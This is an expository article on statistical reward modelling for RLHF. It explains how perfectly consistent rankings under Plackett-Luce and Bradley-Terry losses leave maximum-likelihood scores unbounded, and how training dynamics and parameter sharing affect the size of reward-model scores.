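# Perfect separation in ranked human feedback: whether Plackett-Luce pseudo-comparisons keep reward-model scores finite

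## How rankings of responses become reward scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences among responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly under the reward model. The statistical methods used in the second step are decades older than language models. People who use them for races and consumer tests know that when the rankings never contradict one another, no finite set of scores fits them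 best.

To collect the preferences, developers show an annotator several responses to one prompt, and the annotator ranks them. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. For the image-editing benchmark in *EditScore* (2025), experts ranked five edited images at a time, discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, and could put images of similar quality in the same tier.

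A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the final hidden state, a vector that encodes the text so far, into probabilities for the next word. In a reward model, a linear layer turns the hidden state at the end of the response into a single number, called the response's score or reward. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the usual form as $r = w^\top h + b$, where $r$ is the score, $h$ the hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. The architecture does not bound $r$ from above or below.

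An annotator who ranks three responses gives only their order, not a reward score for each, so developers need a probability model that connects orders to scores.

### The Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models

For whole rankings the classic choice is the Plackett-Luce model. It gives each item a positive number, the item's worth $\alpha$, and treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best item from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. At each step an item's chance equals its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, derive this from Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$, best first, is then

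$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k + \alpha_{k+1} + \dots + \alpha_K}.$$

Suppose three responses A, B and C have worths 6, 3 and 1. A comes first with probability 6/10. If A comes first, B takes second place with probability 3/4, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 1/10 × 3/9, or about 0.03.

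A worth must be positive, whereas the output of a linear layer can be any real number. Reward modelling therefore uses the logarithm of the worth, $r = \log \alpha$, as the score, and the same formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}.$$

In the example the scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the ranking A, B, C still has probability 0.45.

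With only two items a single choice remains, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, the one most reward models use. The chance that A wins depends only on the gap $d = r_A - r_B$. A gap of 0 means even odds, and the gap of 0.69 in the example means that A wins two times in three. At a gap of 5 the chance is already 99.3 percent.

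Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what this assumes about annotators. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true score and compares the results, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. Under these assumptions, a gap of 0.69 between the true scores means that two in three annotators would prefer A, and a very large gap means that almost none would prefer B.

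Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, which for one pair is $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. Suppose A beats B in two comparisons out of three. If $p$ is the chance that A wins, the likelihood is $p^2(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 2/3$, so the best-fitting gap is again 0.69. Without A's single defeat, any increase in the gap would raise the likelihood.

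### Whole rankings or pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses can enter the loss in two ways. The listwise loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The pairwise loss splits the ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. Five images without ties make ten pairs. The example ranking in *EditScore* has one image on top and two tiers of two tied images below it, which leaves eight pairs because the experts expressed no preference within a tier.

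The two losses are close but not the same. For the ranking A, B, C, the three pairs have probabilities 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4. Their product is 3/7, or about 0.43, while the listwise model gives the ranking a probability of 0.45. The product treats the three comparisons as independent, so it assigns a seventh of the total probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. The dependence among pairs also matters in training. Lambert recounts that shuffling the InstructGPT pairs into the dataset one by one made the reward model overfit. Nine ranked responses to a prompt yield 36 pairs, all from one annotator's ranking. The developers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

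Theory does not settle whether the listwise or pairwise loss is better. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites a proof by Zhu and colleagues that the listwise loss uses large samples more efficiently. It also cites Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting the same rankings into pairs can take less computation and work better in experiments. In the paper's own tests, a vision-language model ranked three, four or five camera frames from simulated robot-arm tasks, and the reward models learned from those rankings with one loss or the other. In each of the three tasks, the listwise loss matched or beat the alternatives for at least one ranking length. Picking the best of three lengths after the fact makes any method look better, so the result is better evidence that the listwise loss performs about as well as the alternatives than that it outperforms them.

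In practice, most reward models are trained on pairs of responses. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common reward-model objective is based on the Bradley-Terry model, and pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, and the largest beat every existing open reward model on seven benchmarks. They also found that, in an older family of 27-billion-parameter models, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other families. NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 pairs.

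Listwise losses are less common. Lambert mentions Starling, an early pair of chat models whose developers used a Plackett-Luce loss. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) applied one to robot navigation in *HALO*. People answered yes-or-no questions about what the robot could safely do, and software turned the answers into a ranking of candidate movements.

Some recent systems replace this kind of score with a generative reward model, which reasons about two responses in words before judging them. The NVIDIA report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones, and the later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that uses one with 235 billion parameters. However, Lambert observes that generative judges tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Runaway scores are a problem for models that learn a score by maximum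 likelihood, such as Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce reward models.

### Offset and scale

Adding the same constant $c$ to the scores of A, B and C multiplies every exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula by $e^c$, which cancels between numerator and denominator. Scores of 101.79, 101.10 and 100 therefore give the ranking A, B, C the same probability as scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. This constant, the prompt's offset, can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the likelihood, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The zero point of the scores is therefore "arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

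A prompt's offset does not affect choices among responses to that prompt, but it can distort choices across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4. Some models learned each prompt's average rating, and others learned only the differences within a prompt, which left their offsets free. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that learned only differences ranked responses within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent. But when picking the top 30 percent of responses from a pool of many prompts, they chose responses with an average rating 0.118 points lower than the other models' picks.

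The scale of the scores, meaning the size of the gaps between them, does affect the likelihood. Doubling the scores of A, B and C changes their worths to 36, 9 and 1. The order stays the same, but the probability of the ranking A, B, C rises from 0.45 to 36/46 × 9/10, or about 0.70. The data therefore have to determine the scale, and they can do that only if some annotators disagree with others. Scale also matters after the fit, because the last step of RLHF trains the language model on the scores themselves and not just on their order.

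### Free scores and shared parameters

The Plackett-Luce model originally used free scores, meaning a separate parameter for each item. That works when there are few items and they are often ranked together. Turner and colleagues use a set of NASCAR results as a test case, with 83 drivers and 36 races of 42 or 43 drivers each, so the average driver appears in about eighteen races. Public chatbot leaderboards have the same structure on a larger scale. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot.

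Most responses to prompts, by contrast, appear in only one ranking. With pairwise data, as Sun and colleagues point out, a dataset of $N$ responses typically has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response is compared once, whereas consistent estimates of $N$ free scores from random pairs require at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Longer rankings help less than the number of pairs suggests, because a response ranked among nine takes part in eight pairs, but all eight come from the same ranking. For the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork models, free scores would mean up to 52 million parameters, nearly all of them estimated from a single comparison. Free scores would also be useless for scoring new responses from the language model, because they exist only for responses that annotators have ranked.

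A reward model gets round this with shared parameters: one parameter vector produces the scores of all responses to all prompts. The simplest version is linear,

$$r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \varphi(x, y),$$

where $\varphi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one per feature. The gap between two responses is then $\theta \cdot (\varphi(x,y_1) - \varphi(x,y_2))$. With the Bradley-Terry loss this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace back to work by Springall in 1973.

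For example, a response's score might be 0.5 times its number of correct steps plus 0.2 times its length in hundreds of words. Response A has three correct steps in 100 words and scores 1.7. Response B has one correct step in 200 words and scores 0.9. The gap is 0.8, so A should win 69 percent of the time. If A wins and the fit therefore raises the first weight to 0.6, the gap grows to 1.0. The change also raises the score of a response to another prompt, with two correct steps in 400 words, from 1.8 to 2.0, although no annotator has seen that response. If each response had its own free score, A's win over B could not have changed the score of this third response.

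*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear reward model. Language models graded responses on 89 behavioural criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and ranked the same responses. The paper then fitted one weight per criterion, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. The head of a neural reward model has the same form, with the hidden state $h$ as the features and $w$ as the weights. The constant $b$ is the same for all prompts and cancels from every gap. In most neural reward models, however, training also changes the features. In *CRISP*, for instance, training adjusted the whole network along with the head. The linear model describes such a network exactly only if its lower layers stay fixed.

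The R package PlackettLuce, by Turner and colleagues, estimates a separate worth for each item. By default, it adds a few invented comparisons between the real items and a hypothetical one, which gives every item's worth a finite best estimate even when the rankings never contradict one another. A reward model instead computes all its scores from a shared set of parameters. If people's rankings are perfectly consistent, do the same invented comparisons still keep the scores of the ranked responses finite? If so, are the model's parameters also finite, and are its scores moderate on responses that nobody has ranked?

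## Why consistent rankings have no finite best fit

Suppose an annotator compares responses A and B once and prefers A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood of this judgement is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. The likelihood rises from 0.73 at a gap of 1 to 0.99995 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches 1 because $e^{-d}$ is positive for every finite $d$. A larger gap always fits better, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, or, as statisticians also say, is infinite.

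A ranking of $K$ responses behaves in the same way. Dividing the top and bottom of each factor in the Plackett-Luce formula by $e^{r_k}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j>k} e^{-(r_k - r_j)}}.$$

Each exponent contains the score gap between a response and one the annotator ranked below it. If the scores follow the annotator's order, multiplying them all by a number above 1 widens every gap and raises every factor. With worths of 6, 3 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.45. Multiplying the scores by five raises this to 0.97, and multiplying by ten instead raises it to 0.999.

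Only a contradicting judgement can stop this growth. If A wins two comparisons out of three, the best-fitting gap is 0.69 because B won once. With more than two items, the contradiction can also be indirect. Even if C never beats B, a win for C over A and a win for A over B together limit how far B's score can rise above C's.

### The win-loss network

In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out which records of wins and losses contain enough contradictions for free scores to have a finite best fit. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates the condition as a requirement that, however one splits the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if every comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. Such a network is called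 strongly connected.

Hunter gives a short argument for why the fit fails without this condition. If the first group won all its comparisons with the second, doubling the worth of every item in the first group makes each of those results more probable. Comparisons within a group keep their probabilities, because the ratios of worths there stay the same. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so no finite set of worths fits best.

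The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the $n$ items of a strongly connected network are ordered by score, with a range of $R$ from top to bottom. At least one pair of neighbours must be $R/(n-1)$ or more apart. Because the network is strongly connected, some item below that gap has beaten some item above it. The model gives this win a probability of at most $\sigma(-R/(n-1))$, which tends to zero as $R$ grows. The likelihood therefore also tends to zero, so its maximum lies at finite scores. Hunter shows that this maximum is unique once the offset is fixed, and that the condition carries over to Plackett-Luce rankings, where an item counts as beating every item ranked below it. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same condition for every linear constraint that fixes the offset.

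Turner and colleagues illustrate the condition with four items and five comparisons:

| Winner | Loser |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A |
| B | C |
| C | A |
| A | D |

A, B and C are strongly connected, because A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. D has one loss and no wins. Without D, the best fit puts B's score 0.84 and C's score 0.42 above A's, and the four remaining comparisons have a joint likelihood of 0.077. Putting D back multiplies this by $\sigma(r_A - r_D)$, which is below 1 for any finite scores. The likelihood of all five comparisons therefore stays below 0.077 and approaches it as D's score falls towards $-\infty$. A, B and C keep their finite gaps, so only D's score becomes infinite.

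Turner and colleagues then change the data so that A and B are level with each other, C and D are level with each other, and no comparison links the two pairs, which leaves the network disconnected. The best fit gives A and B equal scores, and C and D equal scores, but the gap between the pairs can take any value without changing the likelihood, so there are infinitely many finite best fits. Adding one comparison, in which A beats C, makes the pairs weakly connected, meaning that all the wins between them go one way. The likelihood now increases as the scores of A and B rise together, away from those of C and D. In the limit, B is certain to beat D, although nobody has compared the two. The PlackettLuce package stops with an error when users ask for plain maximum likelihood on either dataset.

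Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this into a rule for every pair of items. If paths of wins run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If paths run only one way, the probability is 0 or 1. If no path connects them, it is arbitrary. They add that fitting software usually hits its iteration limit because some estimates do not exist.

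Real records can easily fail the condition. In the 2002 NASCAR data, four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to drop them before fitting the model. But even a driver with one race can have a finite score. P. Jones entered a single race and finished fourth, and the drivers ahead of and behind Jones also met in other races, with different results that supply the missing paths.

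### One prompt and its annotators

Preference data for language models rarely contain such links, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The network for a whole dataset therefore splits into at least one cluster per prompt. This split is harmless by itself, because it leaves only the prompts' offsets undetermined. But for finite scores, each prompt's network must also be strongly connected, and a single ranking never makes it so. Wherever the ranking is cut in two, the upper part has won every comparison with the lower part, so with free scores every gap in the ranking is infinite.

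The same failure occurs with fewer comparisons than a full ranking. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge five of their own solutions to a problem. In each trial a model made only four comparisons, which formed a tree, a network that links all the items without loops. Without loops the answers cannot contradict each other, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit never has a finite solution. The team therefore added a penalty on large scores. Strictly, the scores have no bound, although the paper says this of the likelihood, which cannot exceed 1.

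A second annotator can restore a finite fit under both the pairwise and listwise losses, though the scores can differ between them. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each pair is split one to one, so the pairwise loss gives all three the same score. With the listwise loss, A and C have equal scores by symmetry. If both have worth 1 and B has worth $b$, each ranking has probability $b/((2+b)(1+b))$, which peaks at $b = \sqrt{2}$, so B's score is about 0.35 above the others.

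However, the scores are finite only if annotators disagree at every level of the ranking. If several annotators each rank all $K$ responses to a prompt, the free scores have no finite best fit exactly when, for some $m$ from 1 to $K-1$, all annotators put the same $m$ responses in their top $m$ places. Those $m$ responses have then won every comparison with the rest. If one annotator ranks A, B, C and another A, C, B, then B and C get equal scores and A's lead over both grows without limit. Adding annotators would not limit A's lead as long as all of them put A first.

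Such unanimity often arises by chance. If two in three people would prefer A to B, three randomly chosen annotators all agree a third of the time, and five all agree 14 percent of the time. If nine in ten would prefer A, five annotators all agree 59 percent of the time. Hunter points out that an infinite estimate always has some probability under the model, even when all the true scores are finite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes an earlier guarantee for data in which every item is compared with every other. The guarantee requires enough comparisons and true scores that lie close together.

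### Separation with shared parameters

With shared parameters, a direction that would improve a free-score fit may not be available to the model, so the condition for a finite fit depends on the features. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, found it for logistic regression, and it therefore applies to linear reward models. Write $\varphi_i$ for the features of response $i$. No finite maximum exists if some $\theta$ satisfies

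$$\theta \cdot (\varphi_i - \varphi_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever an annotator ranked } i \text{ above } j,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one such pair. If no such $\theta$ exists, the likelihood does have a finite maximum.

Adding a growing multiple of $\theta$ to any parameters $\theta_0$ never shrinks a gap between a winner and a loser, and it keeps widening at least one. The likelihood therefore keeps rising, so no finite $\theta_0$ can be the best fit. Data with such a direction are perfectly separated. Statisticians call the separation complete when all the inequalities are strict, in which case the likelihood approaches 1, and quasi-complete when some are equalities, as in the example with D, where the likelihood cannot exceed 0.077.

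Free scores are a special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Butler and Whelan show that the logistic-regression condition then reduces to Ford's. Even a linear reward model with only a few weights may rank every training pair correctly. Its data are then completely separated, so doubling all the weights improves the fit, and doubling them again improves it further.

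In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) check for separation with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. Applied to rankings, the program finds the $\theta$ that maximises the sum of all the terms $\theta \cdot (\varphi_i - \varphi_j)$, with no term negative and every weight between $-1$ and 1. The data are separated if the maximum is above zero, and a finite fit exists if it is exactly zero.

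Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extend the condition to a wide family of models for choices and rankings. The condition does not depend on the shape of the logistic function. For example, a model with normally distributed errors has a finite fit on exactly the same datasets as the Bradley-Terry model. Developers therefore cannot avoid separation by switching from Bradley-Terry to a closely related model.

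The choice between the listwise and the pairwise loss doesn't affect whether a finite fit exists. For a complete ranking, Sablica and colleagues show that only the comparisons between neighbours matter. If $\theta$ does not shrink the gap between first and second place or the gap between second and third, it cannot shrink the gap between first and third, which is their sum. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight neighbouring pairs therefore settle the question for all 36 pairs. Both losses fall whenever these gaps widen, and both become infinite if one of the gaps goes to $-\infty$, so they fail on the same data and in the same directions. For free scores, *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition for both losses.

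### How sharing removes separation, and how features bring it back

Take four prompts with two responses each. In every pair, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and one annotator judges each pair once. With free scores, all four gaps are infinite. Now suppose the reward model has length as its only feature, measured in hundreds of words, so that the length difference is 1 in every pair. If the annotators prefer the longer response in three pairs and the shorter one in the fourth, the likelihood is

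$$\sigma(\theta)^3 \, \sigma(-\theta).$$

The likelihood peaks where $\sigma(\theta) = 3/4$, so $\theta = \log 3$, or about 1.10. No pair has conflicting judgements, but all four pairs share the parameter $\theta$, and the longer response won three of them and lost the fourth. If it had won all four, $\theta$ would have no finite best value.

Adding one more feature can remove the finite best fit. Suppose the model also counts correct steps, and the two responses have equally many in the first three pairs, but the shorter response has one more in the fourth. A weight of 1 on length and 2 on correct steps then gives the winner a lead of 1 in all four pairs. The fourth judgement no longer contradicts the others, so both weights can grow without limit.

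Sharing therefore helps only as far as it restricts the scores. In *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) study a Plackett-Luce model that combines free scores with shared parameters. For their tennis data, each player's score is a free score plus an effect of age shared by all players. They show that if the items' features never change between comparisons, one can fit such a model by fitting the free scores alone and then splitting the result into two parts. The fixed features add nothing to the fit, so sharing can cure separation only if the shared parameters replace the free scores.

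### How many parameters it takes

The four pairs also illustrate a general result about how often separation occurs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, took $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and asked how many of the $2^N$ ways to divide them into two classes a plane through the origin can reproduce. In preference data, each point is the feature difference between two responses, and its class says which response won. A plane that reproduces the classes corresponds to a $\theta$ that ranks every pair correctly. If the points are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent, the number is

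$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With four comparisons and one feature, the formula gives 2 separable sets of outcomes out of 16, the two in which the longer response always wins or always loses. With two features, 8 of the 16 are separable, with three features 14, and with four features all 16. If annotators chose by tossing coins, the chance of separation would rise from one in eight with one feature to certainty with four.

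When judgements are coin tosses, separation is certain if there are at least as many features as comparisons, and has a probability of exactly one half if there are twice as many comparisons as features. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives both facts from Cover's formula. In high dimensions, the probability falls abruptly around this two-to-one ratio. With 100 features, 160 coin-toss comparisons are separable more than 99.9 percent of the time, and 240 only about 0.5 percent of the time. The linear reward model of Gaebler and colleagues, which has 89 behavioural criteria, would reach a probability of one half at 178 comparisons. Repeated points lower the odds because points that are not in general position have fewer separable divisions, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. For example, if two annotators disagree about the same pair,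 no $\theta$ can satisfy both.

Real annotators do not toss coins, and that makes separation more likely. Candès and Sur analysed judgements that follow a logistic model with normally distributed features. They let the number of features $p$ and the number of observations $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio. A finite fit then almost certainly exists if $p/n$ is below a threshold and almost certainly does not if it is above. Without an intercept, which cancels out of comparisons anyway, the threshold is

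$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}\left[(tV - Z)_+^2\right].$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. $V$ is the true gap between two responses, divided by its standard deviation $\gamma$ and counted as positive when the better response won. If $\gamma$ is zero, the judgements are pure noise and $V$ is also a standard normal variable. The expression then equals $(t^2+1)/2$, and its minimum, at $t=0$, is Cover's one half. If $\gamma$ is very large, the better response always wins and $V$ is always positive. A large negative $t$ then makes $tV - Z$ negative almost every time, so the threshold falls to zero. In simulations with 4,000 observations each, the boundary between finite and infinite fits closely followed the formula. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other link functions and a wider class of feature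 distributions.

The more reliable the annotators are, the more comparisons per parameter a finite fit requires. This complicates reward modelling, where developers try to make annotations consistent. A linear head on frozen layers may still have enough data, depending on how noisy the judgements are. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a common size, the 82,000 pairs used to train the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model would provide about twenty comparisons per weight.

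A reward model whose layers all change in training usually has far more parameters than comparisons. Cover's theorem does not apply to it directly, because its scores are not linear in its parameters. But if some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of the head doubles every gap and improves the fit. Repeated doubling brings the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1. A network with billions of parameters can usually find such a setting if it trains for long enough and no pair appears with opposite verdicts. The model then has no finite best fit, just like the free scores, even though all its parameters are shared. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. The actual scores are finite because training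 stops after finitely many steps, but they depend on how fast the gaps grow and when the developers stop.

Theoretical work on RLHF often avoids the problem by assuming a bound on the length of $\theta$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, defines the estimate as the best-fitting $\theta$ whose length is at most $B$. A best fit then always exists, but on perfectly separated data its length is exactly $B$. The data therefore determine only the direction of $\theta$, and the size of the scores depends on the researcher's choice of $B$.

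### Certain preferences and single judgements

An infinite gap is sometimes correct. If everyone would prefer a correct answer to a string of random letters, the true probability is 1, and the Bradley-Terry model can express that only with an infinite gap. But when annotators judge each pair only once, the fitted gap can be infinite even if the true gap is finite.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the first should beat each of the others 73 percent of the time. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The estimated gap between the first two is close to the true value of 1. The estimated gap between the first and the third is $+\infty$ if the first wins their single comparison (probability 0.73) and $-\infty$ if the third wins (probability 0.27).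 If the third wins, a system that picks the highest score chooses the third option.

More data would help if it covered every option. Zhu and colleagues note that the estimates converge to the true scores as the number of comparisons grows, provided each pair keeps a fixed share of them. This guarantee does not hold when some pairs are rarely compared. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the estimates' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. Most responses in preference data are rarely compared, since they appear in only one ranking.

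The maximum likelihood estimate of the score gap is $+\infty$ whether a unanimous result comes from one judgement or a thousand, but a thousand judgements are much stronger evidence of a large gap. One judgement is always unanimous, so it provides no evidence that a preference is certain. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it rules out only gaps below $-2.9$, so the losing response may well be the better one. A thousand unanimous judgements of the same pair rule out every gap below 5.8, which supports a very large gap but not an infinite one.

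With shared parameters, evidence can also accumulate across pairs. Suppose annotators judge 10,000 different pairs once each and always prefer the response without a factual error. If the reward model's only feature is whether a response contains an error, its one weight is estimated from all 10,000 judgements, and a very large value is reasonable. A bigger network could also rank every pair correctly by fitting an accidental detail of each, but then only one judgement would support each large score gap. Both models reach 100 percent training accuracy, and in both the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps grow.

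## How fast the gaps grow during training

For a single pair with free scores, one can calculate exactly how fast the gap grows, and therefore how large it is when training stops.

Suppose A beats B once and both scores start at zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(d)$ in small steps. Each step raises A's score, and lowers B's, by the learning rate times $1 - \sigma(d)$. This factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong result. If the steps are small, one can treat training as continuous, with time $t$ equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Because both scores move, the gap grows at the rate

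$$d'(t) = 2\,(1 - \sigma(d)) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d}}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^d$ and integrating from a gap of zero gives

$$d + e^d = 1 + 2t.$$

| Training time $t$ | Gap $d$ | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 94.8% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 99.95% |

At first the gap grows in proportion to $t$. Later $e^d$ dominates the left side, so the gap is close to $\log 2t$, and each tenfold increase in $t$ adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The gap reaches 20 when $t$ is about 240 million. Since $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, doubling either has the same effect.

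If $n$ annotators judge the pair and all prefer A, the summed loss makes the gap grow $n$ times as fast, so $2t$ becomes $2nt$. At $t = 1$, one judgement gives a gap of 0.8 and a thousand give 7.6. Stopping early therefore restores the distinction between one judgement and a thousand, which the maximum likelihood estimate loses.

### Linear models

When many pairs share one parameter vector, the growth is still logarithmic. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models in which some $\theta$ ranks every training pair correctly. If the learning rate is constant and small enough, then

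$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the shortest vector that gives the winner a lead of at least 1 in every pair. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than $\log \log t$. The length of $\theta$ therefore grows like $\log t$, while its direction settles on that of $\hat\theta$. This is the largest-margin direction: among all vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

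This happens because each pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to its prediction error, which is about $e^{-d}$ for a large gap $d$. A pair with a gap of 5 has about 150 times the prediction error of a pair with a gap of 10. Late in training, almost all of the change in $\theta$ comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, and this change widens those gaps.

In the earlier example with four pairs and two features, a weight of 1 on length and 2 on correct steps gave every winner a lead of exactly 1. No shorter vector does so, so this is $\hat\theta$. Gradient descent therefore makes the two weights grow as $\log t$ and $2 \log t$, apart from constants. By $t = 1{,}000$ they are about 7 and 13, although the data consist of only four judgements.

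The theorem also covers free scores, a special case of the linear model. For a single ranking under the pairwise loss, the shortest vector places neighbouring responses one unit apart. With nine responses, each tenfold increase in training eventually adds 2.3 to every gap between neighbours and about 18 to the gap between first and last place. The annotator gave only an order, so the even spacing comes from the training algorithm.

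As the gaps grow, the loss on new pairs can rise while the share ranked correctly improves. If the model's limiting direction ranks even one validation pair wrongly, the loss on that pair grows with the weights, and the total validation loss rises like $\log t$. Suppose a reward model ranks 72 percent of new pairs correctly and gives every pair a gap of the same size. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.59, when the gap is 0.94. Widening the gap to 5 leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the loss to 1.41, about twice that of a model that gives every pair even odds.

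Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They therefore advise developers to use the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This advice suits a reward model less well than a classifier, where only the top class matters, because reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores.

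### Deep networks and Adam

For some deep networks the outputs also grow like $\log t$. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is usually the number of layers. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations have this property if they have no bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct, the length of the parameter vector grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so the outputs grow like $\log t$. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, but it may not give the largest margin overall. The proof does not cover transformers, the networks behind most reward models, because their residual connections and normalisation layers break the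 scaling rule. The theorem for linear models still applies to a reward model's head if the lower layers stay fixed.

The logarithmic rate also depends on a roughly constant learning rate. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs the training loss was below $10^{-800}$, which requires the correct digit's score to exceed every other digit's score by more than 1,800 on each training image.

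Adam, the optimiser most language-model developers use, has a similar effect without any change to the learning rate. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the steps do not shrink with the gradients as the gaps grow. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear model on separable data, the loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. The gaps therefore grow at least in proportion to that sum, rather than to its logarithm.

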